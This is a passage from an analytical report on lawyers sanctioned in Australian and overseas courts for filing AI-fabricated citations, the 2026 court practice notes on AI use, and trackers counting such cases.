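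The barristers told the court that they had helped prepare the documents but had not used AI themselves, and they accepted responsibility. All three lawyers conceded that they had not verified the authorities. The court referred Ms G to the South Australian regulator and both barristers to the Victorian one. It ordered Ms G alone to pay the other side A$10,000 for costs wasted by the errors. The lawyers' failure to explain the errors adequately was one reason for the referrals, according to *King's Counsel, Junior Counsel, Solicitor Sent to Disciplinary Bodies Over AI Mistakes* (McGrath-Cohen, 2025) in the *Australian Financial Review*.

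### The decisions of 2026

In *Oberoi v Douglas*, the court never got an explanation for the false citations. Justice Kristen Walker of Victoria's Court of Appeal could not find several quotations in the cases cited for them. (*Re Walker* is named after the dead woman, not the judge.) After her associate checked the document, the judge concluded that seven of the cited cases did not exist and that twelve quotations did not appear, at least in full, in their cited sources. *Disciplinary referral for lawyer caught using AI* (Neilson, 2026) reports that her chambers emailed the solicitor, a Queenslander, and got no reply. They wrote again, copying in the firm's managing partner. The solicitor acknowledged that email and promised a proper answer, but never sent one.

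Walker referred the solicitor to the Legal Services Commissioner, as the practicable course when a lawyer will not explain. The solicitor had not admitted using AI, so Walker treated it as potential use. This made little difference, because Walker considered non-existent authorities a failure of diligence whatever their origin. She also dismissed the client's application because of delay, not because of the citations. The application had barely progressed in ten months, with repeated breaches of the court's directions. As this case shows, false citations may be one symptom of a badly neglected matter.

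News outlets reported on *Dey v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship (No 2)* on 21 September 2026. A migration lawyer, Gurdial Singh Ranji Singh, had filed submissions citing six invented authorities. His client lost, and the minister asked the court to make Singh pay some of the costs personally. Singh opposed this in submissions filed on 1 March 2026, which cited five more invented authorities. He withdrew them on 5 May.

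The court identified the AI material in both documents, and Singh admitted using AI only when the court asked for clarification, according to Neilson (2026), in *$9k penalty for lawyer's 'unacceptable' use of AI*. He also missed two hearings on costs. He accepted that his second set of submissions had cost the minister money, but wanted to pay no more than A$1,500. Judge Simone Bingham ordered him to pay A$9,600, on top of the A$6,700 his client owed.

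She considered his remorse genuine and a repeat unlikely. But Carolino (2026) reports in *FCFCOA sanctions lawyer for improper genAI use in migration case* that she publicly reprimanded him by naming him in her reasons and orders.

### What explains the differences

| Case | False material | Explanation | Outcome in court or from the regulator | Lawyer named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dayal* (August 2024) | List and summary of authorities | Used legal software and did not check; apologised and repaid costs | Referral, then restricted practising certificate (August 2025) | No |
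| *JNE24* (August 2025) | Four citations | First described a research mistake, later admitted relying on AI | A$8,371.30 in costs; referral | No |
| *Re Walker* (November 2025) | Four citations | Did not know of hallucination or the guidelines; apologised promptly | Reprimand | Yes |
| *Mertz (No 3)* (December 2025) | Fictitious citations in two documents | Solicitor blamed a paralegal; barristers had not used AI | Solicitor: A$10,000 in costs and referral; KC and junior: referral | No |
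| *Oberoi* (March 2026) | Seven cases, twelve quotations | None | Referral | No, but the firm was |
| *Dey (No 2)* (September 2026) | Eleven authorities in two filings | Admitted when the court asked; apologised | A$9,600 in costs; public reprimand | Yes |

Candour accounts for some of this. The lawyers in *JNE24*, *Mertz* and *Oberoi* changed their explanations, left them incomplete or gave none, and judges referred them all. Rizkallah explained herself within two days of the first query and got a reprimand. Outside Australia, dishonesty also attracts much heavier penalties than carelessness. *'Out of character'* (Mach, 2026) reports that an Ontario tribunal suspended a lawyer for six months for lying about her use of ChatGPT, although she had no disciplinary history in a 30-year career.

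*Dayal* does not fit this pattern, because the solicitor admitted the error, apologised and paid, yet received the most severe outcome in the table. One reason is that his is the only referral in the table with a known result. A referral can take a year to produce a result, so the entries for *JNE24*, *Mertz* and *Oberoi* cover only what the court did. The regulators may have treated those lawyers more severely or done nothing.

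The judges also seem to have different ideas of what a referral is for. Moore and Walker treated it as a way to find out what happened, so he saw no use for one when he had the facts, and she made one because she did not. In *Dayal* and *Mertz*, the judges also wanted regulators to know about the problems AI was causing, which makes a referral worthwhile even after a full confession. That view is closer to Sharp's position in *Ayinde*, under which almost every lawyer in the table could have expected a referral. Whether a lawyer is referred might therefore depend on the judge, even when the facts are the same.

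Repetition should weigh heavily, because a lawyer who errs again after a warning cannot plead ignorance. It did in England, where a disciplinary tribunal in 2026 struck off a foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations while defending himself before it, according to Rose (2026), in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*. The tribunal relied on his repeated failure to verify his submissions, according to Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*. Singh also filed invented authorities in his own defence, but the orders that Carolino lists do not include a referral, whereas the lawyer in *JNE24* was referred for four citations in a single set of submissions.

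The expense lawyers caused others explains fairly well how much they had to pay. The three costs orders were all between A$8,000 and A$10,000, although one lawyer had cited four false authorities and another eleven. Rizkallah, whose false citations had caused the other side little expense, paid nothing.

Seniority has affected sanctions less than might be expected. The KC in *Mertz* received the same referral as his junior, and only the solicitor whose paralegal had used the AI had to pay. Position within a firm has mattered more. Moore held Rizkallah's role as principal against her, the Board removed Dayal's right to practise as a principal, and Murphy had earlier spared a junior solicitor in *Murray* but made her firm pay.

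### Naming the lawyers

Courts hid the lawyers' identities in four of the six cases. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession says this is becoming common practice in Australia when a court refers a lawyer to the regulator in the public interest and leaves the investigation to the regulator. Sometimes there is no published decision. In October 2025 the South Australian Employment Tribunal announced in a media release that it had referred a practitioner for citing fake cases, but the matter was still not in official case records when the UNSW researchers finished their review.

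The table is consistent with that explanation. Every court that made a referral withheld the lawyer's name, and the two courts that decided on a penalty themselves published it. The rules that protect parties in family and refugee cases are not the only reason for the secrecy, since the parties in *Oberoi* are named. Courts have a fair reason to withhold the name, because a lawyer under referral has not yet had a chance to answer the regulator, and an online judgment naming the lawyer would damage their reputation whatever the regulator decided. Moore recognised this damage when he counted publication as a significant consequence in its own right.

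But the reason no longer applies once the regulator has finished. The Board restricted Dayal's practice but still used his pseudonym in its public statement, so a client reading it could not tell which solicitor it was about.

An English judge, Recorder Howard, named a barrister who had cited fake cases, mainly to protect potential clients. There was a real possibility that she would offer her services to the public. He thought people hiring her needed to know that she had misled a court, though unintentionally, and in his view did not properly understand what she had done wrong. He called this a "strong and overwhelming factor", according to Legal Futures' *Barrister self-reports to BSB after citing fake cases in skeleton*. The argument is strongest for lawyers who work alone and take clients directly, because nobody else is likely to be checking their work.

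Some judges have preferred to name the employer rather than the employee. In *Cork v Smith*, a junior solicitor at the large firm Pinsent Masons researched a point of insolvency law with AI, which invented the text of a rule. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) recounts that the firm was named and the solicitor was called "Lawyer A". This puts the publicity on the organisation that can change its training and supervision. The *Oberoi* judgment also lists the firm, as the applicant's representative, without naming the solicitor, though perhaps not to shift the publicity.

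The current Australian practice also gives lawyers who worry mainly about publicity a reason to tell the court less. Rizkallah gave the court enough information to decide her case, and it published her name with the decision. The solicitor in *Oberoi* gave no information, so the court referred her and left her name out, though she may yet face a heavier penalty. Courts could remove this incentive by withholding names at the referral stage and leaving regulators to publish them if they impose a serious restriction.

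### Whether penalties deter

Moore makes the conventional argument for deterrence, that other lawyers take more care when they read about a penalty, and that more of them need the warning as AI becomes more common. Lawyers should be easier to deter than most people because they follow court decisions for a living, their income depends on a licence and a reputation, and the precaution takes little effort. Personal costs orders also affect people who never use the AI tool themselves, so after *Mertz* a solicitor has a financial reason to find out what her paralegals are using.

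A penalty can influence only lawyers who see the risk. Suppose that checking all the citations takes an hour, worth A$400 to the lawyer, and that a costs order would be A$10,000. On money alone, checking is worthwhile if the lawyer puts the chance of an order above 4%. Doubling the order halves that threshold to 2%. But a lawyer who believes that the tool doesn't invent cases puts the chance at zero, so a larger order would not make checking seem worthwhile.

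Rizkallah told Moore that she had not known AI tools could fabricate citations, although news of *GR* had gone around the world less than two weeks before the court queried hers. The Board had already restricted Dayal's certificate by then, but it did not publish its statement until 2 September, so a heavier penalty for Dayal could not have made any difference to her. A compulsory hour of training might have helped.

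Singh's case is harder for supporters of deterrence to explain, because he cited invented cases while trying to avoid a personal costs order. The prospect of a financial penalty did not make him check his citations. However, it is unclear from accounts of the case whether anyone had challenged his first set of citations before he filed the second, so he may not have known that his use of AI had caused a problem.

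The number of cases has kept growing. By August 2026, a year after the action against Dayal, AI misuse was a fixture of Australian courtrooms, according to *Blame the chatbot* (Neilson, 2026). In the UK, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by early September, 15 months after Sharp's warning in *Ayinde*.

These counts are weak evidence that penalties fail. Many people who file false citations represent themselves, so no professional regulator can discipline them. Lawyers' use of AI has also been growing, and judges now know what to look for. If twice as many lawyers used AI and courts caught twice the share of false citations, detected cases would double even if each user had become half as likely to file one. A proper test of deterrence would compare the rate of false citations among lawyers who use AI before and after a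 well-publicised penalty, and that rate cannot be calculated from the counts of detected cases.

There is better evidence that penalties can prevent repeats by the same lawyer. Another solicitor has to supervise Dayal's work, which would prevent a repeat even if he had learned nothing. Rizkallah undertook to check every citation against an authoritative database before filing and to keep an internal record of any AI use. This is only a promise, but it is specific, and a court would be unlikely to excuse a breach.

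Heavier penalties for honest mistakes could do harm by making lawyers less willing to admit them. A lawyer who finds a fabricated case in a filed document can tell the court at once or quietly substitute a clean version, as happened in *Mertz*. If both lead to the same referral, some lawyers will choose the substitution because it might go unnoticed. To encourage disclosure, courts and regulators need to keep a wide and visible gap between the penalties for reported and hidden mistakes. Ontario's six-month suspension for lying kept that gap, but the treatment of Dayal did not, since he lost his practice despite confessing.

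## New court rules on AI in 2026

In *GR*, Justice Elliott told lawyers to follow the Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines on AI. At the time, fewer than a third of the lawyers who answered the regulator's census had read them. The court replaced the guidelines with a practice note in May 2026, and three other courts issued their own rules between April and June. All four make users responsible for checking AI output. Australian courts still disagree about whether to restrict AI and when lawyers should disclose that they used it.

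### The Law Reform Commission's report

The new Victorian rules grew out of an inquiry by the Victorian Law Reform Commission. The first submissions in *GR* had misquoted the commission's 2014 report. The inquiry's report on AI in courts and tribunals is dated October 2025, two months after the judgment. It reached Parliament in February 2026, according to *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026), a summary of the reforms by the law firm Hall & Wilcox.

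The Commission proposed eight principles: access to justice; impartiality and fairness; accountability and independence; privacy and data security; transparency and open justice; contestability and procedural fairness; efficiency and effectiveness; and human oversight and monitoring. People it consulted warned that principles alone would not be enough, so it drafted model guidelines that add practical instructions to the principles. Under contestability, for example, court users have to be ready to identify the passages AI produced and explain how they checked them. Under efficiency, the Commission reminds users that AI may save time but they need to leave enough time for checking.

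The Commission wanted every Victorian court, and the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal (VCAT), to adopt the same guidelines. These would expressly cover criminal cases, which the 2024 guidelines did not, and would apply to witnesses and experts as well as lawyers and litigants. People could use generative AI to prepare submissions if they checked the references, without using AI, against sources known to be accurate. Anyone making a witness statement or character reference would have to confirm that it was accurate and represented their own view. Experts in civil trials would have to disclose their use of AI, as experts in Victorian criminal trials already do.

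The Commission's report first cites Elliott's remark in *GR* that following the guidelines was essential, to show that courts expect compliance even though guidelines are not enforceable. It then summarises the case to illustrate the risks of preparing submissions with AI. It does not examine why the prosecution agreed without checking, and none of its recommendations for court users covers lawyers who receive someone else's draft.

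The Commission let the courts choose between guidelines and a practice note, though it thought a practice note might reach more lawyers. A practice note also has more authority than guidelines. The Supreme Court expects lawyers to know and follow its practice notes, and may consider a breach when managing a case or deciding who pays costs, although practice notes do not have the force of law.

### What SC Gen 25 requires

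The Supreme Court of Victoria's practice note SC Gen 25 took effect on 14 May 2026. It allows lawyers, litigants and witnesses to prepare court documents with AI if they follow its rules. On the same day, the court barred its judges from using generative AI to decide cases, although they may use approved tools to help with research, summaries and proofreading.

Court users are responsible for the content of their documents whether or not they used AI. This rule helps when nobody will explain where an error came from, as in *Oberoi*, because the court doesn't have to establish that AI was involved. Any court user can face a costs order over an inaccurate document. Lawyers who rely on unverified AI output also risk a personal costs order and a referral, both of which judges were already using.

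AI content needs "meaningful human control", a phrase that also appears in court guidance from Alberta, Canada. Court users should check the facts, proofread the text and adapt it to the case. They should also verify that the cases, statutes, textbooks and articles cited exist and support the legal positions attributed to them, and that each quotation is accurate and comes from the right source. These steps come almost word for word from a 2024 guide by the Supreme Court of Singapore, which the Commission had recommended copying. For people without lawyers, the court suggests AustLII, official legislation websites and the resources of the Law Library Victoria.

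Asking an AI tool whether a case exists does not count as verification, even if a different tool produced the citation. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, gave an example in a speech to barristers, *Change at the Bar and the Great Challenge of Gen AI* (Bell, 2025). A woman representing herself before a Queensland tribunal had cited *Crime and Misconduct Commission v Chapman*, which the tribunal's deputy president could not find. When the deputy president asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT listed places to find the decision and described a solicitor's fight against suspension from practice, but there was no such case. A name and citation in the prompt make it easy for an AI tool to generate a plausible summary, so a second tool can seem to corroborate the first without looking anything up.

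The Supreme Court of Victoria added an exception, missing from the Commission's model, that lets users check AI content against original source material stored in a generative AI tool. A lawyer whose research software displays the full judgment can therefore read it there, but cannot rely on the software's summary. The exception is sensible because publishers are building AI into legal databases, and lawyers would gain nothing by opening the same judgment elsewhere.

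The court can also direct people to provide more information about documents they produced with AI. They must be prepared to identify the AI-written portions and explain how they verified them. SC Gen 25 does not require them to keep a record of this, but few lawyers could give those details weeks later without one, especially if several people had edited the draft. In practice, the rule encourages lawyers to keep the kind of log that the UNSW review of AI cases recommended.

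### What the court left out

The biggest change from the 2024 guidelines is that routine disclosure of AI use is no longer encouraged. Those guidelines encouraged parties to tell each other when they had used AI for a task, and encouraged people without lawyers to name the tool in their documents. Under SC Gen 25, court users don't have to disclose AI use in submissions unless the court asks, but they must still avoid misleading the court or an opponent about the nature of their work. This is consistent with the court's earlier statement to the Commission that it saw no need for disclosure, certification or restriction of AI in submissions.

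The court also dropped its comparison between specialised legal tools and general chatbots. It now distinguishes public tools from closed ones, which have controls to keep information private. The same verification steps apply to both. The warning about made-up cases now also covers made-up legislation.

### The practice note applied to *GR*

SC Gen 25 came nine months after *GR* and does not apply to what the lawyers did in August 2025. The case is still a good test of the new rules because Elliott set out the errors and the emails in detail. Under those rules, a court document is anything a person files with the court or provides to it, so even the emailed copy of the first submissions would count.

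| What happened in *GR* | Paragraph | What SC Gen 25 would require |
|---|---|---|
| The first submissions cited cases that did not exist or did not apply | 7.4(c) | Checking that each case exists and supports the point |
| They contained invented quotations from a minister's speech and a law reform report | 7.4(c) | Checking each quotation against its source |
| The revised version cited legislation that did not exist | 7.4(c) and (d) | Looking up each provision in a reliable source |
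| The defence checked the early citations and assumed the rest were accurate | 7.2 and 7.4(c) | Checking all AI-generated references, not a sample |
| Counsel did not properly review the revised version | 6.1 and 7.4 | Applying the same checks to every version |
| The court asked how the document had come before it | 7.5 and 7.6 | Being ready to identify the AI passages and explain the checks |
| The prosecution agreed without checking the references | No clear rule | Depends on whether a joint document counts as the prosecution's own |

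Anyone who followed paragraph 7.4 in full would have found all the recorded errors, but so would a lawyer who followed the 2024 guidelines or simply read every authority. The new text adds a clearer description of the work, which makes it harder to mistake a partial check for verification.

SC Gen 25 deals poorly with an opponent who agrees to a document without reading it. Paragraph 6.1 makes court users responsible for "their" documents. Joint submissions arguably belong to both parties, and Elliott directed both to explain them. But the steps in paragraph 7.4 apply only if someone has used generative AI, and an opponent who receives a finished draft may not know that. The 2024 guidelines were better because they extended responsibility to anyone who relied on a document's contents, and the drafter was expected to disclose the use of AI. The court's new warning about referrals mentions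 lawyers who "rely on" unverified output, which could include a prosecutor who adopts a defence draft. An explicit instruction to check the draft would be fairer to that prosecutor.

Paragraph 7.6 might fill part of the gap. If both parties to a joint document must be able to identify its AI-written portions, the party that did not draft it has to ask the other which portions those are. The court could settle the matter by adding a sentence that requires each party to joint submissions to verify the references or tell the judge that it agrees only with the conclusion.

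The threat of a personal costs order is also weak in a case like *GR*, because the opponent had approved the document and the court did much of the extra work.

SC Gen 25 does not specify which member of a legal team should do the checking. In the 2025 census, 45% of lawyers said their workplace had no AI guidelines, so many firms have no rule of their own. The court also left out the Commission's reminder to allow time for verification, which is good advice for a team rewriting submissions the day before a hearing.

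### Rules in other Australian courts

The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), issued on 16 April, comes closer to specifying who should check a document. Some documents in that court must name the person responsible for preparing them. If AI was used in the preparation, the court expects that person to have confirmed that the authorities exist and support the propositions they are cited for, that the cited evidence exists, and that any chronology is accurate. Nobody had signed the first submissions in *GR*. Bell's speech mentions a signature by the prosecution, but Elliott's chronology does not support this. A rule like the Federal Court's would have required the submissions to name someone responsible for checking them, although in joint submissions that person might come only from the side that wrote them.

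The Federal Court requires the use of AI to be disclosed for some evidence. Witnesses must disclose if AI summarised or analysed information behind a statement of fact or an opinion. Anyone presenting images or recordings must disclose if AI generated them. Disclosure is also required if AI was used in another way that could affect whether the court admits the evidence or how the court uses it. The disclosure goes at the start of the document and explains where and how AI contributed. Submissions have no similar standing rule, but the court can require disclosure in any individual case.

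On 29 May the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia, which heard *Valu*, *Dayal* and *JNE24*, issued a direction for all its users. They must independently verify AI output and should be able to explain, if required, which tool they used and how they reviewed its output, according to the court's *Practice and procedure update* (2026). The court can disregard improper material, make costs orders and make referrals. Lawyers must give private experts a copy of the direction and ensure that the experts certify they have read it. Courts might usefully ask lawyers to certify that they have read it too.

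According to Hall & Wilcox, Victoria's County Court adopted the same verification steps as the Supreme Court, the same rule against using one AI tool to check another, and the same warning to lawyers about referrals and personal costs orders. VCAT has its own practice note. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of court rules current to 9 June, includes none for Victoria's Magistrates' Court or Children's Court, so the Commission's plan for common rules across the state was still incomplete.

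The Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) records that Queensland's Supreme Court issued Practice Direction 5, "Accuracy of References in Submissions", in 2025. The state's District Court, Land Court, Planning and Environment Court and civil tribunal all adopted it. Its title refers to the accuracy of references rather than to AI. This is a good framing for cases like *GR*, because a duty to check references need not depend on whether the reviewer knows that AI wrote them.

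Later in the year, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews federal government decisions, adopted a direction warning of regulatory action against lawyers who breach their obligations (Carolino, 2026, *Administrative Review Tribunal adopts practice direction on generative AI use in proceedings*). In October, Carolino (2026) reported in *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use* that lawyers who fail to comply with the court's guidelines could face disciplinary proceedings and personal costs orders.

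New South Wales has much stricter rules. Its Supreme Court's practice note SC Gen 23, in force since February 2025, prohibits people from using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references. It also requires a statement that they have not done so. Experts need the court's permission before using AI to draft a report. Lawyers and litigants may use it for submissions, but they must verify in the document itself that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant, and they cannot rely solely on AI to do this.

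If a written verification of this kind had been required in *GR*, the defence would have had to tell the prosecution that AI had contributed to the draft and have someone vouch for every citation. SC Gen 25 requires neither step. The verification might still have been wrong, because a lawyer who assumes the later citations are accurate can vouch for them in good faith.

Other courts in the state apply the same rules. The Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note* (2026) adopted them from 12 January 2026, along with any future amendments. The rules may change. In November 2025, Bell (*Use of Generative AI*, 2025) invited lawyers to comment on SC Gen 23 by 18 December, and the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession still listed it as under review in June 2026.

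### Whether to restrict AI

On 29 August 2025, two weeks after the judgment in *GR*, Bell said he was "unapologetic" about his court taking a more cautious approach to AI than any other Australian court. He used *GR* to illustrate two of his eight kinds of AI error: citations that do not exist and invented quotations from material such as parliamentary speeches. He also worried about biased or outdated training data and the loss of confidential information.

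His main argument for the ban is that an affidavit should contain what the witness knows, without AI strengthening, diluting or embellishing it. This is a better case for restriction than fabricated citations are, because a judge can look up a citation but has no comparable way to check what a witness remembers. The New South Wales ban would not have prevented the errors in *GR*, because they were in submissions rather than evidence.

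The main objection to these restrictions is that they disadvantage people without lawyers. A representative of the Federal Circuit and Family Court told the Victorian Law Reform Commission about a man with limited reading and writing skills who had repeatedly failed to produce an acceptable statement of claim, the document that sets out a case. He then used ChatGPT, disclosed it, and produced a statement clear enough for the case to proceed. Without ChatGPT, the court might have struck out his claim. The New South Wales ban does not cover statements of claim, but it would prevent the same man from using ChatGPT to write his affidavit, while his opponent's lawyer could draft one for the opponent to approve.

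Bell answers that a lawyer may faithfully record a witness's account but may not improperly reformulate it, and that AI should have no greater freedom. Michael Legg, a law professor, adds that lawyers have duties of candour and honesty, which software does not. Both points are sound, but they do little to help someone who cannot afford a lawyer. The Federal Court's approach seems a better compromise. It lets people use AI to prepare evidence but requires them to disclose uses that could affect the evidence's value, so the other side knows what to ask about in cross-examination.

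Bell also fears unequal access to the technology itself. Legal publishers and large firms are developing systems with better safeguards, while people without money rely on public chatbots. Banning AI in affidavits does not reduce that gap in legal research, where fabricated citations arise.

Experts need permission to use AI, and Law Firms Australia, which represents large firms, told the Commission that applying for it could add time and cost out of proportion to the risk. Bell said that nobody had applied in the first seven months. That could mean that experts didn't need AI, that the procedure had put them off, or that some had used AI without asking.

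### Whether to require disclosure

Disclosure would tell a judge or opponent which documents need special attention. The Victorian Bar wanted lawyers to disclose the use of generative AI in submissions and certify that the author had directly verified the content. VCAT initially favoured disclosure too. In the 2025 census, 68% of lawyers agreed that they should have to disclose their use of AI in litigation.

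The Victorian Law Reform Commission disagreed with requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI, mainly because AI is becoming too common for disclosure to mean much. The Commission noted that some lawyers may not realise they are using AI, now that it is built into tools such as Google Search. They could break a disclosure rule without knowing, while more cautious lawyers would declare AI use on everything.

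Suppose that 5 of every 100 submissions contain fabricated citations, all generated by AI. If 20 of the 100 were prepared with AI, disclosing AI use would narrow the search to those 20, a quarter of which would contain fabrications. If 90 were prepared with AI, disclosure would exclude only ten, and about one in 18 of the rest would contain fabrications, so a judge would do almost as well to check all 100.

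The Supreme Court of Victoria made a simpler objection to the Commission. It said submissions need to be accurate and helpful, and disclosing AI use does not make them so. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration of AI use, whereas courts in Singapore and New Zealand generally ask only when they have a reason to. The Law Institute of Victoria, the solicitors' professional body, also advised its members to be ready to tell opponents and the court about AI use if asked. Its guideline is dated 13 August 2025, the day Nathwani apologised.

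Disclosing AI use could help or harm people without lawyers. InTouch, a Victorian family violence service for migrants and refugees, thought it might prompt someone to help a person whose first language is not English check the document. But it could also lead a judge to distrust an accurate document because of how its author wrote it.

The objections are convincing against a general disclosure rule, but weaker against disclosure to an opponent who is about to adopt the document. In *GR*, the defence could have told the prosecution in one line that AI had helped and that nobody had checked the later citations. That would have taken almost no effort, and the prosecution was best placed to act on the warning. The 2024 guidelines encouraged this kind of disclosure, and the court could have kept that guidance for joint documents while dropping it for others.

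### Whether existing duties are enough

In a speech on 26 May 2026, Richard Niall, the Chief Justice of Victoria, called the approach of most Australian courts "non-prescriptive, permissive, cautionary" (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2026). Under this approach, people are free to use AI but must still meet their existing duties. Niall argued that cost and delay threaten access to justice, and that earlier technology did not seem to have made justice more accessible. He said that for AI to do better, it must benefit the public as well as the legal profession. He thought national consistency desirable but expected it to develop gradually.

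A court that relies on existing duties also avoids arguments about what counts as AI and does not need to rewrite its rules whenever a new product appears.

These duties already existed in *GR* and did not prevent the errors. Niall gave some of the reasons. He said that most users have at best a rudimentary understanding of how the tools work, and that it would be unwise to assume everyone will approach each task critically. He wanted investment in training and in developing junior lawyers' judgment.

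His court's own trials of AI suggest more specific advice. Niall said that judges and staff were avoiding tasks that need a lot of checking, and choosing ones that do not require complete accuracy or whose output is easy for a person to check. Asking a chatbot for authorities does require complete accuracy, because every citation has to be right, and the output is easy to check only if the tool links each claim to the relevant passage. SC Gen 25 tells lawyers how to verify AI output but does not help them decide which tasks to give to AI.

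Existing duties are a particularly poor fit for self-represented litigants, who have no professional obligations. The Victorian Law Reform Commission recommended the same rules for them as for lawyers, because several courts thought different standards would be unfair. Judge Porter, whom the Commission quotes, said that lacking a lawyer's duties does not give litigants "a free pass" to adopt AI output uncritically. He suggested that recklessly putting false material before a court might one day amount to contempt.

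The rule is much harder to follow without legal training. Anyone with internet access can search for a case name on AustLII, but it is more difficult to tell whether the case supports an argument or whether a later decision has overturned it. If litigants cannot work this out, the judge has to. Bell warned that this could place "an intolerable burden" on tribunals and lower courts, which see most of these litigants and are already short of time.

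Bell hoped that AustLII, with support from government and the profession, might build an AI service on its database, similar to Singapore's AI search tool for its judgments, legislation and parliamentary records. A free tool that retrieved real decisions would reduce the number of fabricated citations and narrow the gap between people who can pay for legal software and those who cannot, though users would still have to read the cases.

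## How often fabricated citations reach courts, and who files them

People without lawyers account for most of the recorded cases in which AI caused problems in court. *GR* was unusual because it was a criminal case and because lawyers on both sides handled the false submissions. Researchers in Australia, France and England each keep a count of such cases. These counts give a fair picture of who gets caught and in which courts, but they don't measure how often AI-assisted documents contain fabricated citations.

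### The Australian review

The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession searched more than twenty databases for its November 2025 review. The databases held judgments and other official records from ten countries whose legal systems are based wholly or partly on English common law. The researchers included a proceeding if the official record mentioned suspected or confirmed use of generative AI to prepare material that a party had filed or relied on. They left out cases they knew of only from news reports.

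They found 520 cases between 1 January 2023 and 30 September 2025. The United States had 319, Australia 87, Canada 57 and the United Kingdom 31. About three-quarters of the 520 came from the first nine months of 2025.

The 87 Australian cases involve AI use or misuse, but not all of them involve fabricated citations. The researchers also found weak legal arguments, documents with procedural defects, and long or incoherent filings that overwhelmed the court and the other side. The count would include a rambling claim drafted with ChatGPT even if every case it cited were real, as well as harmless use of AI that a judge mentioned.

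Self-represented litigants used the AI in 68 of the 87 Australian cases (78%), lawyers in ten, and others, such as expert witnesses or lay advocates, in nine. The review describes five of the lawyers' cases in detail. *GR* is the only criminal case among them, and the others concerned migration (two), family law and native title. The three earlier AI cases that Justice Elliott cited all involved self-represented litigants, which was typical of the Australian cases.

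Australia's second place is odd for a country of its size. Its courts finalised about 1.2 million cases in 2023–24, while American state courts alone handle an estimated 66 million a year. Relative to those caseloads, recorded AI cases are about 15 times as common in Australia. Yet American cases should be easier to find, because anyone can look up filings in federal cases, whereas Australian filings are often private and many Australian courts publish only selected decisions. A more likely explanation is that the researchers found a larger share of the cases in their own country, since they could search only records accessible from Australia.

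### The international and British trackers

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started an international database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. His rule for including cases is narrower than the UNSW one. Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that a court must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, usually a fake citation but sometimes another kind of AI-generated argument. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, and calls this a judgment call. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November.

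Matthew Lee, an English barrister, collects confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors from UK cases, along with related incidents of false citation. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that the collection reached 100 entries on 28 October 2026. He warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly.

| Count | What qualifies | Area | Total |
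|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW | An official record mentions suspected or confirmed use of generative AI in a party's material | Ten countries | 520 (to 30 September 2025) |
| Charlotin | A court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, with some exceptions | Worldwide | 2,334 (23 November 2026) |
| Lee | A confirmed, suspected or disputed AI error, or a related false citation | United Kingdom | 100 (28 October 2026) |

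Because the rules differ so much, one event can appear in some counts and not in others. A litigant who tells the judge that ChatGPT helped with an accurate document belongs only in the UNSW dataset. A case like *Ayinde*, where the court never decided whether the barrister had used AI, easily fits Lee's rule, but Charlotin would have to decide whether to include it. The totals also cannot be added, because the same case may be in all three.

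Counts for the same country also differ. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared American totals in early June 2026. Charlotin had counted 1,058 cases, while the legal publisher Lexis had attached warnings to 889 decisions and its competitor Westlaw to 797. The publishers had a practical reason to add warnings, because when Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his judgment in *Mata*, both databases at first included its full text, with links to other fake cases.

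The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). Lee's tracker, which also covers Scotland and many tribunal decisions, gained almost that many entries in eight weeks.

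In all of the counts, most of the people have no lawyer. Lee provisionally classes 64% of his entries as self-represented people, 18% as lawyers or their teams, and 18% as mixed or unclear. In Charlotin's American cases, about 60% are self-represented people and about 40% are lawyers. The lawyers' share is only about 11% in the Australian data, but the UNSW researchers think official reports may understate lawyers' cases, partly because courts protect the lawyers' identities. The lower figure is therefore poor evidence that Australian lawyers are more careful.

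As in *GR*, the AI system often remains unknown. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the American entries in Charlotin's database. Of 587 entries involving lawyers, 466 listed the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified".

### Whether the numbers are rising or falling

Every count of legal hallucination cases was rising fast until early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in May that cases had gone from two or three a month before Charlotin began his project to about five a day.

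Charlotin's figures have since fallen. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. He also doubts that the problem was ever very large: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. His database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its cases were from the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions he found late. Another 59 third-quarter cases would bring that quarter level with the second, though the earlier quarters would presumably gain some too. The fourth-quarter figure is the least reliable because its decisions are the newest.

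Better models are still a plausible cause of the 2026 fall in reported cases. Liu and colleagues had argued that the problem was not correcting itself, because the number of affected filings kept growing and newer ChatGPT models did not consistently invent fewer citations. But the latest model they tested was GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They also warned that cheaper drafting could lead people to file more, leaving courts with more citations to check even if each document contains fewer errors. This could happen even while reported cases fall, because judges' staff also spend time checking sound citations.

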